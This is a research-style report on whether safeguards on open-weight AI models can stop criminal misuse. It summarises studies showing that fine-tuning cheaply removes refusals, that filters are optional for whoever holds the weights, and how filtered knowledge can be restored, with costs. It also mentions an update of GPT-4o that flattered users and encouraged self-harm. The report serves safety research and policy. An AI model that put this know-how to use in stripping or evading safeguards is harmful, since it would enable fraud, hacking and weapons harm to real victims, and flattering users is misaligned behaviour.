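# Whether safeguards on open-source AI models can prevent criminal misuse

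## Open-weight models, safeguards and the crimes in question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released language models this way, and other developers have released image and video generators. Developers usually train these models before release to refuse requests for help with a crime. But anyone who downloads a model can alter it and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor its use. The question is what, if anything, can then stop criminals from using it.

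### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The model's abilities, from French grammar to organic chemistry, come from these weights, and so does its tendency to decline certain requests. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

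Running a model, which engineers call "inference", means giving it a text prompt and having it compute a reply. This needs no permission and no connection to the developer, but the machine must have enough memory to hold all the weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card. People without the hardware can rent it or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines.

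Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of that. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write up medical notes. Somebody else can fine-tune the same model on harmful questions paired with compliant answers to produce a stripped model, a copy that no longer refuses such questions. This is possible because the safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can change any of them.

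### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access. The first is a model that outsiders cannot use at all. The next three are models that people reach through an app, models that other software can also query (Anthropic's Claude 4), and models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service (OpenAI's GPT-5). The fifth is the open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. At the sixth and seventh levels, developers also publish the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh. Only the seventh level is clearly open source. Llama falls short because Meta attaches a restrictive licence and does not publish the training code.

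Whether a developer releases the training data along with the weights hardly matters to a criminal, who can run and alter a model with the weights alone. It matters more to outsiders who want to check whether the developer removed dangerous material before training.

The distinction that matters for misuse is between the fourth level and the fifth. Models up to the fourth level are closed, meaning users reach them only through a service the developer controls. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a developer who releases a model at the fifth level gives up the power to update filters, cut off a user, watch how people use the model, or shut it down.

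The line between open and closed models is a bit less clear in practice. Customers can sometimes override a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. (The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open-weight models.) Many people also use open-weight models through someone else's service. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in its own apps for nearly two weeks before it published the weights. A fraudster who uses the app is as visible to Moonshot as a ChatGPT user is to OpenAI. The important difference is whether a person holds the weights or only has access to them through a service.

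### The safeguards, and who controls them

A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any measure that aims to stop people from using a model for harm. The earliest is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training text before the model is trained, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training comes next. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it usually declines such requests. Both safeguards shape the model's weights, so any copy of the weights file includes their effects.

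A filter is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller model, that checks each incoming prompt and outgoing answer and blocks what looks harmful. Companies also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests so that they can ban the customer.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous after launch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can recall open weights this way. A model repository such as Hugging Face, where people download model files, can at most take down its own copy.

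Intended victims and the institutions around them provide the last group of safeguards. Banks check for suspicious transfers, companies patch their servers, and firms that make DNA to order screen those orders. These measures target the crime itself, so they work the same way whichever model the criminal used, if any.

| Safeguard | Who controls it in a closed model | Who controls it once the weights are public |
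|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer | The developer up to release; afterwards the holder can try to put the knowledge back |
| Refusal training | The developer | The holder of the weights |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The developer | The holder of the weights |
| Account monitoring | The developer | Nobody, unless the user goes through an inference provider |
| Withdrawal | The developer | Repositories and inference providers, for their own copies |
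| Defences of the victim | Victims, banks, suppliers, police | The same people |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, groups safeguards in much the same way in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It writes that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, while refusal training remains after release but is often easy to reverse.

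The developer can also decide whether to release the model at all. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, perhaps from a few vetted testers to paying customers, and may finally release the weights openly.

### A test for safeguards

In this report, a safeguard is structural if it works without the cooperation of the person who holds the weights. A bank's fraud check is structural, unlike a filter that the user can switch off. The test is whether the safeguard still works when the holder of the weights wants it gone, and how much money, skill and time it takes to defeat.

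The second part is needed because nearly every safeguard inside the model would fail the first part alone. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of AISI and Hugging Face, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. This property, called tamper resistance, is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the weights.

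"Prevents misuse" is usually the wrong phrase for a safeguard on an open-weight model. A measure prevents misuse if a determined person with the weights cannot get the harmful result. It makes misuse rarer if some people who would have tried give up, and more expensive if those who persist have to pay more. Tse and colleagues call the filters that developers publish alongside the weights trivial to disable, but still recommend them because they catch accidental misuse and deter people without much skill. That is a reasonable case for using filters to make misuse rarer, but it doesn't apply to anyone who can edit a configuration file.

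Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the open release, so users had no filter to switch off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so anyone who downloaded the new model still got a far better hacking tool than its predecessor.

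A safeguard can also fail without much consequence if the criminal could have done the same thing by other means. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. It is easy to confuse with tamper resistance, which is how hard a model's safeguards are to remove. A model can add almost no risk even if its safeguards are easy to remove, and one with safeguards that are hard to remove can still greatly increase what the few people who remove them can do.

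### The crimes

The crimes at issue are fraud, sexual abuse imagery, computer intrusion and terrorism, including with chemical or biological weapons. A criminal needs very different things to commit each one.

Fraud probably requires the least capability from the model. A small language model on a single machine can write a thousand fluent messages in the victims' languages. The hard parts of fraud are other tasks, such as reaching victims and moving the money. Refusal training is also least effective against fraud, even before anyone tampers with it, because a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists.

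Synthetic sexual abuse imagery is made with image generators, most of them diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Many of these models run on a home computer, and the user needs little skill because other people have already modified and shared them. Making the image involves no later step at which a bank or supplier could intervene.

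Computer intrusion covers the widest range of skill. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels, from those a technically minded novice could manage to those that require ten or more years of experience in the field. Of the 70 tasks in its comparison of open and closed models, 18 are at the lowest level and 8 at the highest. AISI also runs models against a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on such a network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These prices are for attempts, not successes, and some models get further than others, but the cost of computing is unlikely to stop an intruder.

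Asking a model about chemical or biological weapons takes little computing power, but an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and practical laboratory skill, none of which can be downloaded. The worry is that a model could supply part of the missing expertise. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A single successful attack could kill a great many people, so a measure that deters a few would-be attackers may be very valuable. The same measure might barely reduce the damage from fraud, which comes from volume.

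### Four tiers of actor

"Criminal" is too broad a category for judging how hard a safeguard is to defeat. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of people who might use a frontier open-weight model.

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They rely on ready-made software, on published jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering) and on other bypass tools that somebody else built.
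- Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models. One of these is LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights as they were.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents on it, that is, systems in which the model carries out long tasks by itself.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

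These tiers rank people mostly by their skill with AI, which is only part of what a crime requires. Zhang's scheme has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained chemist who cannot code is an ordinary user under the tiers but a much greater concern under Zhang's scheme.

The chemist does not need to learn to code, either. Tse and colleagues stress that the tiers matter more in combination than individually, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard inside the weights has to be removed only once, so its strength depends on how difficult removal is for the most capable person willing to share the result. By contrast, a fraudster has to get past defences at the victim's end, such as a bank's checks, on every transfer.

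The size of the largest models offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore see the risk from frontier models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right about who can remove the safeguards, but people without those resources could still use a stripped model if even one host sold access to it.

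### The best open models in December 2026

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records. It is the largest open-weight model in the world and close to the best closed ones. At its launch in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, reports Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. Claude Opus 5.5 stood at 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. The capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, was 93 days for K3.1 Pro by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

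Few people could run that model at home. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, set Hugging Face's record for the fastest rise in popularity. It has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Stored at half a byte each, the weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on the gamer's graphics card with room to spare.

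## Why refusals and filters fail once anyone can hold the weights

The pessimistic view of open-weight models is that refusal training and filters can't stop a determined criminal who has the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) made an early version of this case, noting that unrestricted fine-tuning lets people adapt a model specifically for malicious purposes. The argument has four premises.

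1. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights.
2. Whoever holds a copy decides what software runs around it, so every filter is optional.
3. The holder can undo refusal training without destroying the abilities beneath it.
4. When one person does this and shares the result, everyone else can use it.

If all four hold, a criminal who wants a capable model without refusals or filters can get one, however carefully the developer built those safeguards. Few people seriously dispute that copies are permanent and filters are optional. Most of the research is on the empirical question of whether refusals can be removed without making the model less capable.

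### Copies cannot be recalled

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Even this quick deletion came too late to recall the model, and recall is much harder for a developer who discovers a problem after months. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

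Taking a model down still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier for many casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement probably works better on honest users, who mostly want the best model available, than on a criminal who wants the old one because of its flaw.

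Developers of open-weight models also can't make users adopt a fix. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes, a closed lab can patch a jailbroken model. Every user then gets the patch, whether they want it or not. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it, and those exploiting the jailbreak have no reason to switch.

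### The holder decides what runs around the model

A weights file needs a program to load it, pass it the user's prompt and display the answer. When a developer hosts the model, that program and any filter run on the developer's machines, where the user can't tamper with them. A user who runs the model on a private machine chooses which programs to start and can leave the filter out.

The protections on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 depend on who runs the model. Z.AI can put whatever protections it likes on its own hosted service, but The Next Web observes that they no longer apply once somebody runs the weights on other hardware. In August 2026, the French developer Mistral released a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It only works if whoever runs the model installs it, which a company building a chatbot for schoolchildren might want to do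 but a fraudster won't.

Such filters catch accidents, deter unskilled users and, as AISI points out, save honest companies from having to build their own. They provide these benefits only when people want the filter or don't bother to remove it.

A developer could try to make the filter compulsory by tying the model to special secure hardware, or by encrypting it so that it only works on prompts the developer has processed first. Casper and colleagues are doubtful about both. Secure hardware is specialised and hard to organise around. The encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. In any case, a model that only runs with the developer's permission is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. The remaining option is to put the safeguard into the weights themselves, as refusal training does.

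### Refusals come off and the ability stays

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of words of text. Refusal training comes later, is much shorter and doesn't erase that knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. This hinders developers who want to delete specific knowledge, but it helps anyone who wants to strip out a model's refusals without ruining the model.

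Some models have few refusals to remove. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. AISI also met few refusals from recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, but AISI got past those refusals without altering the model.

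For models that do refuse, the question is how much ability the refusals were hiding. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to measure this. They combine two quantities:

- Accuracy is the share of test questions about dangerous subjects that the model answers correctly.
- Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

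Multiplying a model's level of dangerous knowledge by how often it answers dangerous requests gives a rough score for how much dangerous help a user can get. The score is zero if the model refuses every such request or has no dangerous knowledge. The safety gap is the score of a copy with its safeguards removed minus the score of the original.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and, with refusals intact, complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, nineteen times higher, even though the model has learned nothing new. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63.

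The figures in this example are close to the real ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the stripped copies complied with up to 95%, with little change in accuracy.

The gap also grew with model size in both families, because larger models know more. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance is 5% before stripping and 95% after, the scores are roughly as follows.

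| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Score with refusals | Score without refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models score nearly the same with refusals in place, so a developer who tests only the version it intends to publish could easily conclude that the larger model is no more dangerous than the smaller one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, and the company tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had fine-tuned as an attacker might. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

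The score has weaknesses, which Dombrowski and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Ideally, experts would mark a model's answers to realistic dangerous questions, but the researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. So they measured accuracy with harmless multiple-choice questions on neighbouring subjects, and compliance with a separate set of harmful questions that needed a written answer. Because the score multiplies the two results, it overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on the harmful questions than on the harmless ones.

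Guessing also makes small models look more dangerous on this measure than they are. The knowledge questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of them right. If it also complies with 95% of dangerous requests, it scores 0.24 despite being no use to a criminal. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves the smallest Llama model with 30 points of real knowledge and the largest with 60, so knowledge grows more steeply with model size than the raw scores suggest.

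Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that a model has textbook knowledge and will share it, not that it can talk a beginner through a failed experiment.

### The test of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest test of whether refusals survive tampering. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Some imitate an attacker, while others imitate an honest user who accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose.

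For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried up to 40 settings. An automated judge scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers kept the most harmful version among those that lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge. This limit matters because it is easy to make a model comply with every request if you ignore the damage to its other abilities.

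All 21 models failed, each with at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 and still met the condition on general knowledge. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models were already weak before any alteration, including a Mistral model that scored 0.64. Fine-tuning on harmless material also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though much less than deliberate tampering did.

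Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Four of these did little or no better than the ordinary version. The fifth lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it was a much weaker model. Even before any tampering, it got about 18% on the general knowledge test, against roughly 45% for the ordinary model, so few people would choose to use it.

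Hossain and colleagues then applied seven hardening techniques themselves to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did help against a deliberately weak attack. In the best case, tuning a defence for that attack cut the score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening can therefore hinder a half-hearted attempt, but the same defences failed when the researchers returned to full-strength attacks.

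These results fit a wider pattern in which defences do much worse when outsiders test them. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of rounds of harmful fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best results in outside tests are around several hundred. They add that even thousands of rounds might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

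The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* refers to "all 21 leading open-weight AI models", which makes the study sound broader than it was. The models came from three families, and five of them were variants of one model. Several were base models, which had not yet been trained to turn them from text predictors into assistants. Nearly all the work was on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 350 times as many as the largest of these.

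In early tests, the researchers altered two bigger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, about as successfully as the small ones. That range includes models like Qwen3.8-27B, which is popular and fits on a gamer's graphics card. The researchers didn't test the very largest models. There is little reason to expect stronger refusals in those, but removing them takes more equipment and engineering. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from the Llama model with 405 billion weights, their usual software couldn't handle it on the eight data-centre chips they had. They had to write a separate procedure for a compressed copy, and one of their two removal methods didn't work on that copy. They still succeeded, despite being a small research group.

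Hossain and colleagues also studied only safeguards that rely on refusal, not models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. They did not measure whether the altered models would help anyone commit a crime. The judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but a convincing answer about chemistry can be wrong.

### One stripped copy serves everyone

Most people who download a model do not know how to remove its refusals and do not want to. But criminals do not have to do this themselves, because anyone who has a copy with the refusals removed can upload it for others to download.

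Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing its safeguards and sharing the result. The chance that nobody does this is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.000045, so the chance that at least one stripped copy becomes public is about 99.995%. On average, ten people would share a stripped copy.

Nobody knows the true rate, so the table shows how the answer changes with it. The second column of figures assumes 3 million downloads, about as many as gpt-oss-120b was getting in a month.

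| Downloaders who strip and share | Chance of a public stripped copy, 100,000 downloads | Chance of a public stripped copy, 3 million downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 95% |

For a popular model, the conclusion holds even if people willing to do this are a hundred times rarer than first assumed. With 100,000 downloads, the chance of at least one such person stays below 5% only if they are rarer than about one in 2 million.

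The calculation is less solid than a figure like 99.995% suggests, partly because it treats each download as a different person. A company's servers may download the same file many times. If only one download in ten represents a new person, 100,000 downloads means 10,000 people, and the figure falls to 63%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. People's chances of success are linked because they all face the same model. If it is too large for hobbyists to alter, or if someone invents a form of hardening that works, everyone fails together. If there is a 10% chance that nobody who downloads the model can strip it, the probability of a public stripped copy can't exceed 90%, however many people download it. So the calculation shows that a shared copy is very likely if ordinary enthusiasts can strip the model. Experiments show that they can do this with small and medium-sized models.

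10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted thousands of models on Hugging Face that had been stripped of their safeguards. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub built around such models, and classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. People can use them without knowing how to strip a model, or even which model is inside.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of stripped models in cybercrime, reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model. The typical figure must be far lower, since the tenth most popular model had more than 2.5 million. But if most people download the same few models, this supports the argument that a few people's work serves a great many others.

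Some copies may become public without anyone intending harm. A company might fine-tune a model for customer service, weaken its refusals in the process and publish it in good faith. Dombrowski and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from deliberate removal. The relevant rate in the calculation therefore includes some people who have no interest in stripped models.

### What the argument does not prove

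Refusal training still has some value. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Shared copies of models with the safeguards already removed make that skill unnecessary, but a person still has to know that these copies exist, look for one and get it running. Someone who asks a model for help in a moment of anger may well give up after a refusal. It is unknown how many would-be offenders do. Bengio and colleagues describe the real-world effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

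Stripping a model's safeguards can also damage the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that some kinds of removal typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss shrank as models got bigger. Another kind caused hardly any loss. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their condition on general knowledge and looked only for the most compliant version, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

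A model in that state would still write fluently and answer whatever it was asked. A fraudster would soon notice bad emails, but someone asking about toxins might not notice wrong answers. A badly stripped model is therefore unreliable for crimes in which a mistake can kill the person who makes it. This is a real obstacle for someone using an obscure copy from an unknown source, but a much smaller one if other users have already tried several copies and recommended the good ones.

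Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the leaders of the 21-model study, told the University of Waterloo that these weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Training a closed model to refuse doesn't erase its knowledge either. But its developer has other safeguards when a refusal fails, and a developer who releases the weights gives those up.

The argument also applies only to safeguards that the holder of the weights can switch off, not to structural ones such as a bank's fraud checks. Removing safeguards can only uncover abilities that the model already has. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* pointed out in 2023 that adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. The reason to remove dangerous material before training is that it leaves less to uncover.

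A model can lose all its refusals and still not be very dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker would, and that these did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. But that was in August 2025, and the best open-weight models have become far more capable since.

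## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model before release

To leave less for attackers to uncover, a developer can either delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model or filter it out of the training data. Deletion has mostly failed so far. Filtering has held up better than other safeguards inside the weights, and it probably makes sense for some kinds of biology. But a skilled attacker can undo much of it cheaply, and it does little against hacking and almost nothing against fraud.

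### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Deletion, which researchers call unlearning, is the cheaper option because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. In one common method, RMU, the developer fine-tunes the model until text on the forbidden subject produces near-random noise in its internal calculations, while text on other subjects produces the usual results. The model then does badly on questions about that subject.

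The knowledge comes back quickly, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the unlearning method RMU on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they fine-tuned the altered model on medical papers, its errors fell steeply almost at once. A model that had really lost its medical knowledge should have improved more slowly, because it would have had to learn the material again.

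In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and others proposed a more ambitious method, which was to rehearse the attack during training. The training software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on dangerous material, as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous ability comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time, and repeats this over many rounds. Roughly, it looks for weights θ that minimise

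harm(attack(θ)) + λ × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it, "harm" is the dangerous ability the attacker gets from it, and "damage" is the loss of ordinary ability. The number λ is the weight the developer gives to ordinary ability. Refusal training, by contrast, does not account for what happens to the model after release.

The method's weakness is that a developer can simulate only some attacks, and an attacker can choose others. Xiangyu Qi and others later showed that the early tests had overestimated its durability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) did not use the method even as a point of comparison, because it took a lot of computing, was delicate to run, and had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests.

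Hardening looks no more promising in 2026, given how badly it did in tests by Hossain and colleagues. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards remain vulnerable, even to attacks that involve no training, if they leave harmful knowledge in the model.

### How to filter the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, is the best-known test of filtering. They wanted to produce language models with no knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used a public collection of 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects and a multiple-choice test on the same subjects.

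Their filter has two stages.

1. A language model goes through the 24,453 documents and draws up a blocklist of technical terms. A program then searches every document in the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in. This settles the matter for more than 90% of documents.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain dangerous material. The filter removes any document that scores above a set threshold.

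The second stage is needed because harmless documents, such as a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs, may also mention pathogens. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Filtering the whole collection took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training a model did, so a developer with the resources to train a large model can easily filter its data too.

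The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The last 50 billion tokens contained more high-quality and specialised text. They trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final portion. The "weak" filter did the same to the main data but used the classifier on the final portion, removing about 5% of it.

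For most of the training data, both filters were keyword searches that also removed a good deal of harmless biology. The researchers made them broad deliberately because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

Filtering worked quite well. The unfiltered model answered about half the multiple-choice questions correctly, while guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models did much worse, and they were no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't present the answers as a list of options. On general tests outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

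Post-training defences also did well at this point, and slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version. Filtering showed an advantage only once the researchers started tampering with the models.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the documents that had supplied the blocklist. The training ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and used about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. The post-training defences that the researchers compared with filtering failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

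The filtered models' scores on the biology test did not change after thousands of steps of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the post-training defences quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

But 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 the models were originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues admit this isn't much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. They call this the cost of reversing the safeguard. That is a bit too strong, since the attacked models hadn't caught up with the unfiltered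 one, though it would be cheap to continue the attack for longer.

O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. From this they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get substantial help from experts. Material on actual weapons could be even harder to assemble.

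Probably the best argument for filtering is that restoring the missing knowledge may take scarce expertise, which would make a public restored copy less likely. If 3 million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of stripping its safeguards and sharing the result, there is a 95% chance that a stripped copy becomes public. If restoring filtered knowledge takes such unusual expertise that only one in 100 million would do it and share the result, the chance of a public restored copy is 3%. Nobody knows the real rates, but a safeguard that takes scarce expertise to undo can matter even though everybody could use a single shared copy.

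The argument fails when the missing material is freely available, as in the case Maiwald and colleagues studied. They trained protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution.

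The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Leaving these proteins out made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. However, most of this loss was in one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

Then the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which came from an ordinary scientific database, and recovered almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, but it started very low.

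### Stronger filters

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire news story about farming, even if only one sentence is about disease. Rathi and Radford instead filtered single tokens. Their software marked the medical words and phrases in each document, and the model either learned nothing from them or received a blank in their place.

Researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and measured their error in predicting medical text. For the largest model, blanking out medical tokens in the training data raised this error as much as training an unfiltered model with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing.

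Models trained with medical tokens blanked out could also still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, they refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. This had been a worry because a model that has never seen a subject might not recognise a question about it. The models trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

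In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained the model against the forbidden subject, which was medicine. They filtered out medical documents, but every 50 steps they used some of the removed ones to adjust the model's weights in the opposite direction from usual, so that it got worse at predicting them. Then they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on to match an unfiltered one. The results below are for models with about 1 billion weights.

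| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
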